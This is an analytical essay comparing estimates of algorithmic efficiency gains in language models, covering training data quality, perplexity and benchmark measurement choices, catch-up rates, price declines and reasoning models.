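That percentage may not hold for large models. At 10¹⁹ FLOP and 20 tokens per parameter, a model has only about 290 million parameters. The researchers suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from poor text too. A large model would also have to repeat a strictly filtered dataset dozens of times, which may be worse than training on more text of lower average quality. The experiment probably undervalues recipes too, since many inventions of the period help little at this scale because they keep large training runs stable or make them affordable.

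The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, which draws on 22 sources including scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on OpenWebText, probably because such sources help little with everyday questions in English. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the GPT-2 recipe on OLMES but had lower loss on held-out web text. A measure based on perplexity could therefore rank both the recipes and the training datasets differently.

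The combined gain of 1.57 times a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 18 months, much longer than the roughly 8 months that Ho and colleagues found. The researchers attribute the gap to their small models, the fixed tokenizer, the modest context and the different measure of performance. They also did not test synthetic text or text written by paid experts, which could add to the gains from data.

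### Earlier comparisons of training text

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) had already compared text collections with the recipe fixed, at much larger scale. Its models had 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters and used between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. Its main score combines 22 benchmarks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for a perfect result. The table shows scores for models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens.

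| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| Filtered web text, the best tenth by a simple classifier | 41.0 |

The classifier selects text that resembles worked answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. When Li and colleagues trained it to select text like Wikipedia instead, the score fell to 35.7. The program used to extract text from web pages also affected the score. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, replacing the ready-made extracts from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, raised it from 20.7 to as much as 24.5.

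To estimate the compute saved, they compared their models with other developers' models. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens of their final collection answered 50.8% of MMLU questions correctly. Meta's Llama 2 of the same size scored 45.8% after training on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 7 times the compute. Llama 2 trained far past the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues' constants imply that this wasted only about 15% of its compute. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from the text, though the training recipes also differed.

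This is good evidence that text still matters at about 1,000 times the largest budget in the crossed experiment. Leaked test questions probably do not explain the gain, because removing passages that overlapped with MMLU did not lower the score. However, the gain is on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and Li and colleagues found their models less competitive in code and mathematics.

They also compared ten ways of preparing text across model sizes. Scores at 412 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with scores at 6.9 billion, and scores at 2.8 billion correlated at 0.98. Small tests can therefore show which text is better, but not whether its compute-equivalent gain stays the same as models grow. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines this with over 2,000 models and 23 versions of a text collection. Removing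 duplicates, filtering and rewriting changed the scaling behaviour, so gains from data may depend on scale, as the transformer's do.

### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

Epoch AI considers better data the main source of measured progress and credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for this, published in August 2025. Millidge points out that the designs of language models changed little between 2022 and 2024. Qwen3, released by Alibaba in 2025, has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better. Over the same years, developers moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, much of it aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

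Because of the missing combinations discussed earlier, the benefit of better text is easy to mistake for a benefit of scale or design. For example, nobody has released a model trained on GPT-3's text with GPT-4's compute. The original argument rests on experience in the field, not measurements, but it came with a proposal to train both old and new recipes on both old and new text. The crossed experiment has since done roughly that, and its results for small models on easy benchmarks support the argument.

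GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year implies about a million-fold gain over that period, but the differences in design look too small to explain it. Distillation and synthetic text could explain some of the gain, because they transfer knowledge from a large model to a small one, and researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original BERT's abilities with about 3% of BERT's training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, so distillation cannot explain their estimate, and Epoch AI is not convinced that the effect is large enough.

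The most important objection is that the argument is about benchmarks, while the estimate it challenges is based on perplexity. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, expects better data to raise benchmark scores a lot but to reduce perplexity on a fixed text only slightly. If so, data could be the main cause of recent benchmark progress without explaining much of the 8-month doubling time.

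This objection is only partly right. General cleaning may barely lower perplexity on WikiText, but adding text that resembles the test can lower it a great deal, as it did in the GPT-3 reimplementation with Wikipedia. The same change can have opposite effects on the two measures. Li and colleagues replaced a third of their training text with Wikipedia, books, code and similar sources. This raised the benchmark score by 2.2 points when the rest came from C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the rest came from their better, filtered collection. A developer who wanted low perplexity on WikiText might still add Wikipedia to the filtered collection.

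*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a competing explanation, attributing most of its total to the transformer and the better split of compute. Better text could account for some of the 6.5-fold gap between that total and the regression estimate, but Gundlach and colleagues left out data selection because they considered the published estimates too uncertain.

Comparing published models rarely shows whether a gain came from better methods or from different training data. In the discussion below Byrnes's essay, one commenter points out that Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of their compute, and takes this as evidence of better methods. Byrnes replies that Gopher's training collection included about 2.1 terabytes of books, compared with about 0.1 terabytes for the other two, which could also explain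 the result.

Another commenter disputes the distinction between data and methods. Synthetic text comes from an algorithm, so a better way of generating it could count as a better method. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, produced all its own training data, yet few people would describe its success as data progress. A set of mathematics problems with checkable answers is also far more useful once a training method exists that can use it. In such cases the boundary is a matter of convention, and any percentage of progress credited to data depends on where the boundary is drawn.

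Byrnes also tries to break down the saving in a real example. Nanochat, a small open model, cost about $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000, on the benchmark score of Li and colleagues. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from software that makes better use of the chips, and 8 from better text. With hardware excluded, better text would account for about 45% of the saving on a log scale. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that such a split is plausible.

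### How testing practice can look like progress

A year of algorithmic progress changes perplexity by about 10%. Several ordinary testing choices change it by at least as much, but they bias the trend only if they became more or less common over time. The table gives the estimates Ho and colleagues cite.

| Practice | Effect on perplexity | Likely effect on measured progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens smaller than words | About 30% lower in one LSTM | Too fast, through a one-time jump |
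| Longer context | Lower, by an amount that grows with context | Too fast, if longer context does not count as progress |
| Reversing odd text formatting | About 10% lower | Mostly noise, but too fast if it became more common |
| Larger stride | About 10% higher | Too slow |
| Wikipedia and similar sources in training | 32% lower in one comparison | Unclear overall |

**Tokenisation.** Early models usually predicted whole words, while GPT and its successors predict fragments, which lets them build rare words from familiar parts. This creates a risk of comparing losses measured in different units. A loss of 4.0 nats per word becomes 2.9 nats per token if each word makes 1.4 tokens, and perplexity drops from 55 to 17 although the predictions are just as good. Ho and colleagues tried to collect only comparable results, but many papers did not describe their procedure in enough detail to check.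 Adding a term for vocabulary size to the fit gave nearly the same doubling time, although this was a weak test of whether the differing units affect the estimate.

A better tokenizer can also be a real improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 1.68-fold gain, which Byrnes considers too high for ordinary English text. By his reading of the underlying study, the figure comes from applying an English tokenizer to multilingual text. Nanochat's tokenizer compresses text only 0–15% better than GPT-2's, depending on the text.

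**Context length.** A model predicts the next word better if it can see more of the preceding text. Ho and colleagues combined measurements of this effect in Llama 2 with data on how fast context lengths grew. By their rough estimate, the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. If the time terms include the full effect of longer contexts, removing it would lengthen the original doubling time from 8.4 months to between 9 and 21 months.

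It is unclear whether the gain from longer contexts should be removed from the algorithmic share. Inventions such as FlashAttention made long contexts practical, and Ho and colleagues regard the ability to handle them as largely a result of algorithmic progress. But longer contexts also need extra attention operations, which 6ND leaves out, so part of the improvement may come from uncounted physical compute.

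**Preprocessing.** The standard version of WikiText-103 contains oddities, such as detached punctuation, that are rare in training data drawn from ordinary web text. Reversing them lowered perplexity by about 10% in one set of tests. Letting a model adapt to the test text during evaluation can have a similarly large effect. Ho and colleagues expect these differences to act mostly as noise.

A test article is usually longer than a model's context, so researchers move a window along the text. The **stride** is how far the window moves each time. With a short stride, the model sees plenty of earlier text before each scored token. A long stride takes less compute, but tokens near the start of each window have little text before them. Researchers used longer strides as models grew, which makes newer and larger models look slightly worse than they are.

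Most early models trained on WikiText's own training set, which consists of Wikipedia articles that closely resemble the test set. GPT-2 and some others from the same period trained on web text without Wikipedia, so their WikiText perplexities are worse than their general ability would suggest. Later training sets often included Wikipedia again. These changes make progress look too fast if the comparison starts with GPT-2, but over the whole period they could make it look either too fast or too slow.

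Ho and colleagues think their main result holds because a 10% fall in perplexity every year is larger than changes in testing could plausibly produce. This is a good argument against a slow drift in small details, but a weaker one against large one-time changes. Over nine years, a 10% yearly fall reduces perplexity by about 61%. A single 30% drop in only the later models would account for more than a third of that on a log scale. The true bias is probably much smaller, since Ho and colleagues looked for comparable results and longer strides bias the results in the opposite direction. Context length is the most serious concern, because it grew steadily and could explain a large part of the yearly fall.

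### Fitting a measure of data quality

In the March 2024 version, Ho and colleagues attribute about 19% of the improvement from the 2012 RNN to GPT-3 to algorithms. That share covers better methods, better text and any net effect of testing practice. The proportions from the crossed experiment don't apply to it, because that experiment covers later years and uses a different measure. The compute share also includes some work on data, because collecting more text raises D and so counts as scaling.

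A fit could separate text from methods if it included the quality of each model's training data. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality parameter, Q, to the law of Hoffmann and colleagues and test it by deliberately adding noise to training data. One simple way to include such a measure in the data penalty of the augmented law is

(B / D^β_data) · Q^(−γ) · e^(−β_year · (Y − Y₀)),

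where γ measures how strongly quality reduces the penalty. If ln Q rises by q each year and the fit leaves Q out, the estimated time coefficient becomes roughly β_year + γq.

For example, the March fit has a time coefficient of 0.036 for data. If better text accounted for 0.024 of this, 0.012 would remain for methods and testing. Without better text, data efficiency would double about every 28 months instead of every 9. Total algorithmic progress would be the same, but a forecaster could see how much of it depends on finding better text.

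Measuring Q would also reduce the selection bias that Whitfill described, because the fit would no longer attribute the effects of text quality to D. Only differences in methods could still cause this bias.

Quality is hard to measure because it depends on the test. Training on Wikipedia is excellent preparation for WikiText, but Wikipedia is a poor guide for choosing text that improves benchmark scores. One option is to train the same small model on a sample of each collection and use its result as Q. The stable rankings in *DataComp-LM* suggest this could work. But if the choice of text also changes the scaling exponents, one number per collection will not be enough.

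Such a fit would also need access to the training text. Li and colleagues note that developers rarely release it, even when they publish the model, as with Llama, Mistral and Gemma. A regression can instead include a separate term for each developer, as in the study of 809 models described in MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026). That term captures a company's lasting advantage, but it combines the effects of private data and private methods.

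## Extending the method to benchmark scores and newer models

Ho and colleagues' perplexity-based estimate of a doubling about every 8 months covers models published up to 2023. The same fit can't be extended to most leading commercial models from 2025 and 2026, because the augmented law needs each model's parameter count and amount of training text, which developers usually keep secret. Outsiders can sometimes estimate total training compute, but for many models even that estimate is too uncertain to use.

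Perplexity also misses much of what developers now do to improve a model. After pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. This post-training makes the model far more useful but does little to help it predict the next word of a Wikipedia article.

Since late 2024, the most capable models have been reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. These steps use extra compute every time someone asks a question. Perplexity tests don't measure the benefit of these steps, because the model has to predict each token without writing anything first. The approximation 6ND covers only training, so it leaves out the compute used to answer questions.

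Tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming do reflect these changes, but each covers a narrow range of ability. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both do extremely well on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. Most recent benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so none can support a long trend alone.

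### Putting benchmark scores on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, replaces perplexity with a capability score that combines many benchmarks. The researchers used 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and kept only models with results on at least four. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)).

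C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b sets how sharply scores rise around that point. (It has nothing to do with the exponent α in the scaling law.)

For example, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On WinoGrande, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On an imaginary harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it predicts 3% and 65%. If GPT-4 had a score only on WinoGrande and GPT-5 only on the harder test, we could still compare them by using other models' scores on both tests to work out how the tests compare.

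Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. They chose the other 253 values to minimise the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values.

The formula contains neither dates nor compute, so a steady rise in capability isn't built into it. Even so, the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

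A single number can't describe a model fully. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming tasks, while several Claude models do worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. The researchers found that capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that developers publicise than on ones they don't. This difference equals about a fifth of a year's progress, but it was not statistically significant.

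### From capability to an efficiency rate

The next step brings in training compute, F:

C = k · ln F + b.

Here k is the benefit of scale, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. The researchers estimated the rate of progress as follows:

1. They estimated k within families of models that share one training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Three families had enough data, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability.
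2. They used this k to calculate b = C − k · ln F for every model with a compute estimate.
3. They measured how fast b rose among the most capable models of their time, leaving out distilled models. The rise was 0.297 units a year.
4. They divided the rise by k to convert it into compute.

Each year, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, which means it halves every 4.7 months.

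As in the augmented law, the rate is the benefit of a year's research divided by the benefit of scale. The researchers improve the estimate of the benefit of scale, k, by using models from one family. These models share their methods, which avoids the selection bias that Whitfill described. But k comes from only 12 models, all made by one company.

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) |
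|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The published range of 1 to 50 runs from the lowest of these limits to the highest, so it is not a confidence interval for the central estimate. A low k raises the result in two ways, as a low compute exponent does in the simplified law. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the range would be 1 to 10.

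They also tried several other methods:

| Method | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| k from the three LLaMA families | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| The same, with distilled models and a fourth family | 5-fold |
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7-fold (1.1 to 6.5) |
| One regression on compute and date | 20-fold (7 to 40) |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | median 10-fold (2 to 400) |

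The 2.7-fold estimate is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted to all of them overstates the effect of compute. The regression includes the date to avoid this, but date and compute are collinear, which makes k hard to estimate. The regression gives a 20-fold gain, which implies a k of about 0.12 instead of 0.22.

Direct comparison has a different weakness, because a gap between two companies' compute budgets can look like algorithmic progress. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The companies had chosen very different budgets, but treating the gap as a month of algorithmic progress would imply a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

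Contributions from compute and methods add up on the capability scale, so their shares of the improvement are also simple to calculate. Tadepalli calculates from this study that software (algorithms and data) added 0.30 units a year and compute 0.27, which makes software's share 52%. This share is less sensitive to k than the efficiency gain is. With the yearly rises in the family table and a total of 0.55 units, the share ranges from 47% to 73%, while the efficiency gain ranges from 4-fold to 20-fold.

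### Catching up with an existing model

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures a narrower kind of progress, namely how quickly other developers can match a capability with less training compute once some model has reached it. This rate affects how fast a dangerous capability could spread.

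The analysis combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of 5, it picks out the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them. The slope of a line through those record-setters gives the yearly fall in compute. Some of the results are:

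| Score to reach | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 40 | 6 | 17-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold |

The median slope gives a 16-fold fall each year. A weighted average of the slopes on a log scale, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. The median is the better summary because the weighted average depends heavily on a single row, the score of 45, and would be about 25-fold without it.

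The line for a score of 45 starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less estimated compute, but that difference doesn't measure the progress from a week of research. One reader suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model drove the whole result. The author reran the analysis without them and got 44-fold for the weighted average and still 16-fold for the median.

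Selecting the model with the least compute at each level creates a more general bias, because it also favors models whose compute has been underestimated. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports that an early version of its analysis gave rates as high as 200-fold because of a couple of faulty estimates. The lines for the lowest scores also start too high. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, since weaker models from before 2023 lack either a compute estimate or a score.

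Distillation is harder to classify. The analysis does not count the compute that went into the larger model. This is right for studying followers, who can use the larger model's output, but would be wrong for studying the frontier, where there is no better model to learn from. After weighing other studies too, the author's overall guess for the speed of catching up is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

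### What falling prices measure

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of using a finished model. They combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark, which gave them the price of the whole test. This price can change very differently from the price per token, because newer models often cost less per token but write many more tokens. MIRI's rough per-token calculation gives an 82-fold yearly fall, while the price of completing a benchmark fell about 5- to 10-fold.

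They regressed the logarithm of the price on the date and the log-odds of the score, so the date coefficient shows how fast the price falls at a fixed score. To isolate algorithmic progress, they restricted the data to open-weight models, which anyone can download and offer as a service, so competition keeps profit margins low. They then divided the yearly rate of price decline by the yearly improvement in hardware.

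| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after hardware (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |

(They divided by 1.43, on the basis that hardware costs fall by 30% a year. The title of the source they cite refers instead to a 30% improvement in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 would raise both results to about 3.5.)

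The figure of roughly 3-fold depends on the choice of models. The table leaves out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one. With all open-weight models included, the yearly price fall after accounting for hardware is 1.9-fold for the mathematics test and 0.85-fold for the science test, which would be a slight price rise. Gundlach and colleagues prefer the restricted sample because buyers will usually choose the cheapest model that is good enough. The rate also varies with quality. Across all models, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

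Lower prices don't necessarily mean that a model took less compute to create. Developers who train small models for longer, or distil them, use more compute in training so that each answer needs less. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute per answer tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Part of the fall in price may therefore come from shifting compute from answering to training.

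### Reasoning models and the cost of answers

Reasoning models shift compute from training to inference. According to Epoch AI, Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10-fold on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH, meaning that a conventional model would have needed about 10 times the pre-training compute to do as well. This estimate doesn't include the extra compute a reasoning model uses for each answer.

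Whether the change saves compute overall depends on how many questions people ask. Suppose a reasoning model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches a conventional one trained with 10²⁵, and both use 20 training tokens per parameter. They then have about 91 billion and 289 billion parameters. At 2N operations per token, a 500-token answer from the conventional model takes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and a 10,000-token answer from the reasoning model takes 1.8 × 10¹⁵. After about 6 billion answers, the reasoning model's extra compute for answering equals the compute saved in training. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT has close to a billion weekly users, so a service of that size could reach 6 billion answers within days.

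Two models from Alibaba show the same trade-off. MIRI's analysis compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model released about seven and a half months later. The newer model did better with one-eleventh of the training compute, but it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Testing it cost roughly $38, about 11 times the $3.40 for the older model.

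The analyst argues that answers are cheap enough for cost not to matter much when the concern is misuse. Someone who wants to exploit a software flaw, for instance, can easily afford a few dollars per attempt. A reader replied that cost does matter for ordinary economic work, which seems right for anyone forecasting how widely people will use a model.

Higher spending on answers also explains part of the rise in benchmark scores. In Gundlach and colleagues' restricted sample, the log-odds of a correct answer on GPQA Diamond rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 after controlling for the price of running the test. About half the apparent progress therefore coincided with higher spending. On the mathematics test, the same control reduced the yearly rise only from 2.6 to 2.2. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model grew 3- to 18-fold a year, while the price of any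 fixed level of performance fell.

A one-time change of this size can also distort a yearly rate. If other methods improve efficiency 3-fold a year and reasoning adds a single 10-fold gain within a two-year window, the measured rate is about 9.5-fold a year. Another such gain may not follow in the next two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that frontier capability grew about twice as fast after April 2024, at 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35. This is consistent with a jump from reasoning, although the date is a few months too early to fit well. The test used also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

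Post-training as a whole is even harder to measure, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. The only yearly estimate in Epoch AI's review is an informal 3-fold figure from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

### Which estimates really disagree

The main figures now look like this:

| Source | What falls | Data | Yearly fall | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a given perplexity | 2012–2023 | 3-fold | Scale and time rise together |
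| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability | 2023–2025 | 6-fold | Benefit of scale comes from 12 models |
| MIRI | Lowest training compute that matches an existing score | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Selects unusually cheap models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Hardware-adjusted price of completing a benchmark | 2024–2025 | 3-fold | Training can pay for cheaper answers |

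The price estimate and the catch-up estimate are compatible because, as the Qwen example shows, a model can take much less compute to train and still cost more to use. The 3-fold and 6-fold figures for training compute are also compatible. They cover different years, only the 6-fold figure includes some post-training, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

Differences in method explain part of the gap between 6-fold and 16-fold. The benchmark study's median is 10-fold when it compares models directly, much as MIRI does. There is a disagreement of principle over whether to include distilled models, but including them lowers the benchmark study's result only from 6-fold to 5-fold.

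The important disagreement is about how much extra compute improves capability. Estimates of 2.7-fold and 20-fold come from largely the same models and describe the same quantity, so they can't both be right. Settling this would take more families of models, each trained with one recipe at many scales, rather than more benchmark scores.

Agreement between estimates can be just as misleading. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that three figures that seem to independently confirm one trend each describe something different. They are the 8-month halving time from perplexity, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year, and the 3-fold fall in prices. Byrnes thinks the first mostly reflects the transformer's growing advantage at larger scale, and the third mostly reflects distillation from ever better large models.

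Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips perform 60% of the operations they could in theory. The company buys more chips, coordination problems reduce that share to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Counting the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and also counting all the new chips as extra compute, would count one improvement twice. If physical compute means operations actually performed, the whole gain counts as compute.

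Byrnes also finds Amodei's rate implausible because it would imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years. He estimates that better learning methods, apart from the transformer and the corrected split of compute, have added less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. But Amodei gave 4-fold a year as the current rate, and his team had estimated 1.68-fold in 2020. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68-fold to 4-fold over five years, the total gain would be about 120-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold at a constant 4-fold. Byrnes rejects this reading, but a rising rate makes Amodei's guess much easier to believe.

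His wider point is more convincing. The figures of 30% and 6-fold a year are compatible if most of the difference comes from better data, post-training and longer answers. A forecaster needs to know which sources of progress are growing, because they have different limits. For example, chip utilization cannot exceed 100%, and distillation requires a better model to already exist.

Epoch AI's review interprets the same evidence more optimistically, citing the agreement between different approaches. It also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. The review's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. However, the approaches are less independent than they look, because the benchmark, catch-up and price studies all use Epoch AI's data,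 and an error there could affect all of them.

Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, needed a single rate of algorithmic progress for his model of an intelligence explosion. He gave half the weight to the 3.2-fold fall in prices and a sixth each to the original perplexity estimate, the image-classification estimate and the small part of the controlled-experiment gains that does not depend on scale. The weighted average is 0.92 on a natural-log scale, or about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He acknowledges that only the price estimate measures the efficiency of running AI researchers, which his model requires, and that that estimate rests on few models. Knowing the rate of progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, more than all its other inputs together.
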